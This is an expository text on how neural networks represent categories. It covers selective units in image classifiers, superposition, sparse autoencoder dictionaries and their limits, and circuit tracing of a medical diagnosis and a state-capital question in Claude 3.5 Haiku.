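The unit's precision is 90 per cent, because nine of the ten photographs that strongly activate it show butterflies. Its recall, the share of all butterflies that it detects, is only 9 per cent. Lowering the threshold for "strongly active" might let it detect 90 butterflies, but if 8 per cent of the other photographs also pass, that adds 792 false alarms and precision drops to 10 per cent. The unit is not a good butterfly detector at any threshold, although it would seem like one to someone who looked only at the ten images that activate it most.

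Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found units of this kind in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 1,000 classes. They recorded more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers while the network processed 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent. But those 59 were less than 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the data, and 72 monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all.

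The same unit scored 0.92 on the usual selectivity index, which compares mean activations. Its mean for monarchs was 39, so its mean for the other photographs must have been about 1.6. The second mean was low because more than four-fifths of all photographs left the unit at zero. The unit therefore scored high even though many other photographs activated it as strongly as a typical monarch did. A high score means little, since 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in AlexNet's last hidden layer scored above 0.9.

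Under the strictest test, which allows no false alarms, the best unit in the network found 8 per cent of its class. No unit came close to the complete separation that Bowers and colleagues had found in their list-recall network. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, about 99 per cent of the images that activated the unit above that threshold were not monarchs. But monarchs made up only one image in 580, so even a small error rate among the rest produces far more false alarms than hits. Such a unit is a poor detector on its own but can still provide useful evidence to later layers, which combine its output with that of thousands of other units.

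Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what activates a unit. They used a second network to generate images that strongly activated each unit, and asked participants whether the images showed a common object. For 59 per cent of the output units, at least 80 per cent of participants said yes. In the two hidden layers tested, this was true of only 3 and 4 per cent of units.

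Gale and colleagues then examined three units in two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that Network Dissection had rated as the best bus detectors. None reached 75 per cent precision, and at least one had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most strongly. Part of this failure may come from the labels, because each photograph has only one. A street scene with a bus in the background counts as a false alarm if it is labelled as something else. Network Dissection avoids this problem by marking every object's location. The two methods therefore measure different things, and Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology.

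Their result fits the idea that selective units develop when a network must hold several things at once, since AlexNet classifies one image at a time. But the list-recall network was far smaller than AlexNet, and they acknowledge that size could explain the difference. They also mention reports of highly selective units in networks that generate images, which don't have to hold several items at once either.

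In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found the closest artificial counterpart to concept cells in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Some of its units responded to a particular person or character in photographs, drawings and images of written text. One responded to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and also to spiders and the written word "spider". Like the neuron for Mr. T, it responded to associated things, so its category is wider than a single character. In CLIP, as in AlexNet, the images that activate a unit most strongly don't show how many members of the category it misses. Many other units respond to several, often unrelated features. According to *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, such units occur in most deep networks, including current language and vision models.

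### Deleting selective units

Even a perfectly selective unit may have no effect on the network's output. Bowers and colleagues deleted the 33 selective units in their list-recall network one at a time, and presented all 1,000 words singly after each deletion. Four of the units were less active for their letter than for all others. The other 29 were more active for their letter, so deleting one should have made the network fail on words with that letter. On average, it failed on 25 per cent of those words and on at most 1 per cent of the others.

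The average conceals large differences:

| Deleted unit's letter | Selectivity | Failures on words with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| *i* (one unit) | 0.42 | 100% |
| *i* (another unit) | 0.99 | 0% |
| *f* | 0.36 | 81% |
| *k* | 0.73 | 33% |
| *x* | 0.86 | 0% |

The almost perfectly selective unit for *i* was dispensable, perhaps because the less selective unit for that letter was enough. A second selective unit can't explain the result for *x*, which had only one. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network also had a distributed code for *x*. In general, more selective units were not more important. Deleting one of the 14 units with a selectivity of at least 0.5 caused failures on an average of 16 per cent of the words containing its letter, compared with 33 per cent for the 15 less selective units.

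Two of the four units that were less active for their letter had much larger effects when removed. Without the unit that was less active for *o*, the network failed on every word that did not contain *o*. Without the one that was less active for *v*, it failed on 97 per cent of words without *v*. A researcher who labelled them "o" and "v" units because of their selectivity would have predicted failures on words with those letters, the opposite of what happened. Bowers and colleagues conclude that such units are better understood as part of a distributed code for all the other letters.

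Deleting a selective unit from an image classifier mostly harms the unit's preferred class. Removing the bed unit, for example, barely changed overall accuracy. Gale and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results. The monarch unit probably responds to a feature more common in monarchs than in other images, so losing it would hurt that class most even though the unit detects monarchs poorly.

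In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units by adding a term to the training error that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index of the hidden units. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy on new images, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. In another network, trained on a larger set of small photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Training for higher selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

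Image classifiers therefore develop more selectivity in single units than they need, and forcing them to develop even more hurts their performance. But the penalty on selectivity applied only to single units, and a network can still represent a category explicitly as a direction across many units.

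## Categories as directions: superposition and sparse autoencoders

The main channel of GPT-2 small has 768 units, but the model writes about far more than 768 kinds of thing. If every category needed its own unit, there would be no units for most of them. There are many more directions than units, if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. At most 768 can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but two directions chosen at random are usually within two or three degrees of a right angle. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

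*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use this extra room to store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "is a bird" or "is written in French".

"Toy Models of Superposition" starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which it splits into two claims. A network's activity can be broken down into features that can be understood separately, and each feature is represented by a direction. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ have strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activity is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Such representations might be expected partly because a unit in the next layer can read a direction in a single step, and partly because whatever the network learns about a direction carries over to every input that shares it. The best-known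 evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

Deciding which properties count as features is harder. Elhage and colleagues had in mind properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, a definition they admit is slightly circular. By that definition, a category in superposition would have a concept node if the network were large enough.

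### Two features in one unit

The toy model has fewer units than features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features x into the units h and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of biases. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, which the network uses both to write the feature and to read it. Training minimises the average of

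L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

With two features and one unit, the network can store feature 1 and ignore feature 2, or store both with opposite signs. If it ignores feature 2, the best it can do is always guess that feature's average. If it stores both, positive activation means feature 1 and negative activation means feature 2, which works perfectly unless both are present and partly cancel. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. For equally important features, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 if the network ignores one of them and p²/3 if they share the unit:

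| Each feature is active | Loss with one feature stored | Loss with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% of the time | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 20% of the time | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 5% of the time | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, because the error from collisions shrinks with p², while the error from ignoring a feature shrinks only with p. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16.

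Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of rarity and importance, and found that the second feature switches abruptly between being ignored, sharing the unit and having the unit to itself. They compare this to a phase change in physics. Another experiment used two units and five features of different importance. When the features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

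### Three features in two units

Suppose that three equally important features point 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions, which is −0.5 for every pair here. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the network's readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the reconstruction is perfect. Without ReLU, the squared error would be 0.5. Storing more features than there are units never improves a purely linear network.

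If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the network reconstructs each as 0.5, and the total squared error is 0.5. If all three features are active at strength 1, they cancel completely and the error is 3. If each feature is independently active at strength 1 with probability p and otherwise off, the expected loss is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that stores two features separately and guesses the average value of the third has an expected loss of p − p². At p = 0.05, these losses are about 0.004 and 0.048. They are equal at p = 1/3.

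Some collisions make it impossible to recover the features from the activity alone. Features 1 and 2 at half strength produce the same activity as features 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. This is the superposition catastrophe again, but it causes fewer errors when features are rarely active, because the explanation with fewer active features is then usually the right one.

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

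D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. For the triangle, D is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features use exactly two dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 units, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 or ½ over wide ranges of rarity. The value is ½ when two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Features that never occurred together tended to be paired this way, since they can't interfere with each other. Categories that exclude each other, such as birds and mammals, should therefore take few dimensions to store.

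Positive overlaps cause more trouble than negative ones, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also notes. In a pentagon, neighbouring features have an overlap of 0.31, which ReLU lets through. The network can cancel this interference with a negative bias and longer feature vectors. With a bias of −0.45 and a squared length of 1.45, a feature at full strength produces an output of 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0, but a feature at half strength produces only 0.28 instead of 0.5.

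Superposition also changes the effect of deleting a unit or a direction. In the triangle, deleting unit 2 leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 identical. Deleting the direction of feature 2 removes that feature and lowers the readings for the other two from 1 to 0.75. In general, a feature's reading falls to 1 minus the squared cosine between its direction and the deleted one. For a typical cosine of 0.04 in GPT-2 small, the reading would be 0.998, so in a large layer researchers can delete one direction with almost no effect on any other single feature.

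However, the overlaps remain in the connections. A unit that reads feature 1 in the triangle also receives −0.5 from each of the other two features, although these connections serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such accidental connections as a central issue for explaining a model in general rather than one input at a time.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. They chose the features in their toy model, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

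### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find the list. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity x of one layer. The autoencoder then processes each recorded x in two steps:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

In the first step, each of its units, called latents, multiplies the activity by its own weights e_i, adds a bias c_i and outputs zero if the result is negative. In the second step, the autoencoder adds up the latents' directions d_i, each multiplied by the latent's activation, to reconstruct x. The directions together form a dictionary. Training minimises

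‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises activity in the latents, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each x from only a few of them.

The triangle shows why the penalty helps. When feature 2 is active, the layer's activity is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains feature 2's direction can reconstruct this activity exactly using one latent with an activation of 1. A dictionary of directions along the two units needs two latents for the same reconstruction, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. The first dictionary therefore has a lower penalty.

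After training, a latent looks much like a concept node. It connects to every unit of the layer and to no other latent, as in Network 2. It is off for nearly all inputs and, in good cases, on for inputs of one recognisable kind. People can name it and clamp it. But the latents are part of the autoencoder, and the language model runs without them. The model contains, at most, the directions they respond to.

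The method is also expensive. A dictionary of 16,384 latents for GPT-2 small needs about 25 million weights, for a single layer.

A sparse autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without finding meaningful directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time, by having a direction for every possible pattern of activity. Such a dictionary would be useless as a list of categories.

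### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

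One latent responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, including division by zero, invalid inputs and a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 texts for each of four latents matched the latent's description. Texts that strongly activated a latent nearly always matched its description, but texts that weakly activated it often didn't. They found it harder to measure how many relevant texts a latent misses. The monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet had failed in this way, by missing relevant images.

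The researchers also compared latents with the model's own units. For 82 per cent of the latents they checked, no unit in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3. In random samples, the latents were easier to interpret than the units.

Changing a latent's activation changed what the model wrote. Clamping the bridge latent at ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping the code-error latent at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code, while a large negative value made it give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Clamping a latent for addition made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. These experiments show that the directions have specific effects, but they are weaker evidence about what the directions do in ordinary use, because ten times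 the maximum is far outside the model's normal range.

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 followed in June 2024, with 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty on activity with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero. Together with two changes to training, this left only 7 per cent of the latents dead. When the team substituted the reconstruction for the real activity, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on a measure from earlier studies, which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer damages a model so badly that even poor reconstructions get high scores.

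Both dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Concepts that the text mentioned more often were more likely to have a latent. In a dictionary with N live latents, a concept had a 50 per cent chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1/N. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion. The information may still be present when a concept has no latent of its own, since several broader latents can identify it together. For example, latents for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would be enough to identify New York City.

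### One category becomes several

A larger dictionary also splits categories that a smaller one already had, which is known as feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the model had a fixed list of categories, a larger dictionary should mostly add missing ones. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), only about a third of the latents were new after the dictionary doubled in size. The rest represented much the same concepts as before, with fewer latents active at a time.

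Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a small l. Whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the question. But after a split, there may be no single latent for the broad category. Its direction then remains only as a component that the narrower directions share, and anyone who wants to delete "San Francisco" has to find all eleven latents.

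The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to merge categories that the model keeps separate. If "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular directions of length 1, representing a red triangle with two latents adds 2 to the penalty. A single latent for red triangles adds only √2, or about 1.41, which is the length of the combined direction. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 latents to represent them separately and 100 to represent every combination, so only a large dictionary has room for the merged version. Olah's example network also had units for combinations, such as red circles and red squares, but here the autoencoder may have created the combinations itself.

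### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. In one of Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope dictionaries, a latent seemed to respond to tokens that start with S. It was active for most of them but not for "short", although the language model, Gemma 2 2B, could spell the word. A latent specific to "short" was active instead.

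This second latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with "starts with S". But it was about five times as active as the main latent on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers deleted this latent, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. When they first removed its "starts with S" component and then deleted what was left, the deletion had no significant effect, so the narrow latent was representing the broad category in place of the main latent for this word.

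Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a broad category is present in 25 per cent of inputs and a narrower one in 5 per cent, always together with the broad one. If their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two accurate latents incur an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The autoencoder can instead turn the broad latent off whenever the narrow category is present and add the broad direction to the narrow latent's direction. The reconstruction is just as good, and the average penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27.

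Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features that occurred at these rates. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the second could occur only with the first, the latent for the first feature stopped responding whenever the second was present. Any hierarchy of categories can have this effect, so a latent for birds might stay off for penguins if penguins have their own latent.

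They then looked for absorption in hundreds of dictionaries, using the first letters of tokens as categories with known answers. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activity and looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the letter's latents missed. They counted a case as absorption only if deleting one particular other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. No latent identified first letters as well as the probe did. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones.

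The count is probably too low, because it misses cases in which several latents act together. It also can't cover the model's last layers, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another position in the text. SAEBench, a later set of tests, avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this method as more consistent across layers.

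### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that absorption no longer lowers the training error. Their dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activity on their own, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full dictionary. The training error is the sum over all five sizes.

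In the example with a broad and a narrow category, suppose the smallest dictionary has room only for the broad latent. Its squared error on members of the narrow category is 1 if this latent is active on them and 2 if it isn't. Leaving the latent inactive on these members still reduces activity in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

With an average of 40 active latents, the two designs compared as follows:

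| Measure | Standard dictionary | Nested dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. Reconstructing slightly less of the activity didn't necessarily make the model worse at predicting text. When more latents were active, the model predicted text about as well with either kind of reconstruction.

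Bussmann and colleagues also tested whether deleting latents removes one category and nothing else. They trained classifiers on data in which, for example, every nurse was a woman, then deleted the latents for gender and checked whether the classifiers recognised professions more accurately. In the second test, they deleted the latents for one class and measured the effect on classifiers for that class and for others. The nested dictionaries did better than all six alternatives on both tests.

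Much of the damage from absorption therefore comes from the training objective and can be repaired. The researchers still had to choose the five sizes, and that choice influences how broad the first latents are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that retraining the dictionary will produce the same latents.

### Training the same dictionary twice

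Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. The researchers paired latents across the dictionaries to maximize the average similarity between partners, and counted a latent as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

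Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between dictionaries, and the figure fell to 30 per cent for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries, and higher for older designs that penalise activity than for TopK.

Many of the latents that appeared only once still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But a clear meaning is only weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on language models with random, untrained weights also produce latents with plausible descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the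 features the model uses.

A larger study qualifies this. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. (The figure isn't directly comparable with 42 per cent, since the model and the dictionary size differ and the researchers matched only the outgoing directions.)

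Deleting the stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, in 0.18 per cent of positions compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

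Even the unstable directions, taken together, filled much the same region of the layer's activity in every run, with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones. Different runs seem to produce different axes within that shared region, much as the linear network that learned about canaries and oaks could end up with any rotation of its hidden layer.

Researchers can reduce the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents another method, ConSDL, that gives more consistent dictionaries across runs. On 113 classification tasks for language models, its best one or five latents per task did about as well as those of the strongest autoencoders. Consistency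 alone can't show that the model uses a direction, though, because a method that always makes the same arbitrary choice would also be consistent.

### Known categories and simple probes

If a dictionary contains the model's own categories, it should help researchers detect those categories, especially when examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the same collection of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents.

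For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained directly on the layer's activity, including an ordinary linear probe. They picked the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another, first choosing from only the standard methods and then with the latent-based classifiers added. This keeps a method from looking good only because someone tried many versions and reported the luckiest.

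With up to 1,024 training examples, the selection procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score went down slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They reduced the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They made one answer much more common than the other, up to 95 per cent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on a different kind of text from the training examples, such as another language.

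Latents did not meaningfully improve results in the first three conditions, and in the fourth they often did worse than an ordinary probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved the score on the altered sentences by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

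Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier reported a more favourable result. Across 61 known categories, the best single latent predicted the category better than the best single unit of the model's main channel. But single units have no special status in that channel, so they were a weak baseline. An ordinary probe is trained on the category labels, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions without them and discards part of the activity.

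A latent that performs worse than a probe may therefore still correspond to a direction the model uses, especially since the probe may rely on information that the model never uses. But the result does remove one of the better arguments for treating dictionaries as lists of the model's categories. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. For instance, a probe can only test for a category that somebody has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder found a latent for code errors without anyone specifying that category in advance.

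### Categories that need more than one direction

All these methods assume that a feature is a direction with a strength, but some features may not fit. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which can naturally be represented as seven points on a circle. Any single direction in the plane of the circle gives high values to some days and low values to the opposite ones, but it can't represent which day it is, because a position on a circle requires two coordinates. Paulo and Belrose mention 2024 research by Engels and colleagues suggesting that language models contain features that no single direction can represent. They propose that different dictionaries may break up such features in different ways.

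With seven latents, an autoencoder can give each day on the circle its own direction, and each day adds 1 to the penalty if the circle has a radius of 1. With only three latents, it can place their directions 120 degrees apart and build every other point from the two nearest directions. A point halfway between two directions needs both at an activation of 1, since two unit vectors 120 degrees apart add up to another unit vector. If the model's activity is spread evenly around the circle, turning all three directions by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction nor the average penalty, so each training run can end with a different set of directions.

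Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Bhalla and colleagues that makes this argument for multidimensional concepts in general, and their own results fit it. They built an artificial data set with features that shared a small number of dimensions. The autoencoders recovered the shared region in every run, but not the individual features.

For a category of this kind, each of the dictionary's latents covers only an arc of the circle. A latent may look like a concept node for "weekend" or "early in the week" although the model has no such division. Deleting one latent removes part of the arc. To remove the whole category, a researcher has to delete both dimensions of the plane, which means first discovering that the latents belong together.

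## Categories as intermediate steps: tracing a diagnosis inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder can find a direction for a category in a language model, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the category or how the model uses it. The model might use the category to infer one property from another, as Network 2 does, or it might connect the properties directly, as Network 1 does, and represent the category without needing it for that inference.

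Researchers at Anthropic have examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the model. Two of the examples, a medical diagnosis and a question about a state capital, come close to a direct comparison of the two networks.

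### From a model to a graph

Besides attention, which combines information from different words, a language model has layers called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process the information at each word. The researchers start by training a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its units stand in for a piece of the model's computation. The researchers call these units features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

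a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

Here x^ℓ is the model's activity at layer ℓ, a^k holds the activations of the features that read from layer k, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with an autoencoder, training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity. The largest transcoder for Claude has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is about 22 per cent.

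The researchers next fit the substitute to a single prompt. They add the remaining errors back in as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also freeze attention, so each word draws on the other words exactly as it did in the real model. On this prompt, the corrected substitute gives the same output as Claude.

With attention frozen, the total input to a feature is a sum. Each contributing feature adds its activation multiplied by the weight from it to the receiving feature. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution. The graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. They then group features with related meanings by hand and draw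 each group as one box.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change a group's activity in Claude and measure the effect on other groups and on the answer. They choose the labels and groups before they see the results.

Researchers often clamp a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity instead of to zero, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a feature receives 3 from a disease group and 2 directly from a symptom. Setting the disease group to zero leaves the feature active at 2, but setting it to minus its normal value gives −3 + 2 = −1, which switches the feature off. So a feature that switches off under negative clamping may still have a direct connection to the symptom.

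### A disease that the prompt doesn't name

The medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude has to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt.

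In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition activate a group of preeclampsia features, which in turn activate features for further signs of the disease. Pregnancy contributes most to the preeclampsia group, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, are active at the same time.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia group, the features for further signs of preeclampsia switched off, and Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders.

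If Claude had relied mainly on direct connections from pregnancy and blood pressure to visual disturbances, it should have kept its original answer. Instead, it switched to an answer that fits its other candidate diagnosis. Network 2 has no basis for a prediction once its central unit is gone, but a version with one central unit for each disease would switch as Claude did. The new answer is better evidence than the loss of the old one, because general damage to the model could have removed "visual disturbances" but would be unlikely to produce a symptom of the rival disease.

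The disease group has a less clear boundary than a central unit. Some of its features respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", some to any discussion of the condition, and some to discussions of its symptoms. Suppressing the group may therefore have removed part of Claude's representation of the symptoms along with that of the disease.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as a proof of concept with textbook symptoms. They also give graphs for three other patients, without suppression experiments:

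- For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain favour a question about neck stiffness. Features for meningitis are active too, although meningitis is not a likely diagnosis here.
- For a woman with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, features for meningitis favour a question about a rash.
- For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, features for both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) favour a question about chest pain.

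In the last case, the ankle symptoms and breathlessness activate the heart failure features, but the listed symptoms only weakly affect the features for acute coronary syndrome. Asking about chest pain is useful because it helps distinguish the two conditions. Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether Claude chose the question for that reason. Claude may have chosen it because chest pain is associated with both conditions, or because one of them is immediately life-threatening.

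Coarser methods have located medical knowledge in other models. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* examined five models, partly by removing whole layers, and found that Llama 3.3 70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. That would leave many later layers for using a diagnosis, but this kind of map can't show whether the model gets from one symptom to another by first identifying the disease.

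### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The second example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised that the answer to questions about Dallas and capitals is "Austin".

The graph contains both routes. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that make Claude say "Austin". The word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital, and these also make "Austin" more likely. In the direct route, the Dallas features themselves make "Austin" more likely.

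Ameisen and colleagues measure a node's total influence on the answer by adding up all the paths between them. If A is the table of direct contributions, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, the table of total influences is A + A² + A³ + … The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths with one intermediate node, and so on. For example, suppose "say Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from Texas and 0.1 directly from Dallas, and Texas gets 0.8 of its input from Dallas. Dallas then has an influence of 0.1 directly and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through Texas, so four-fifths of its total influence of 0.5 passes through the category.

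Interventions on Claude had mostly the effects that the graph predicts:

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, while "Texas" hardly changes |
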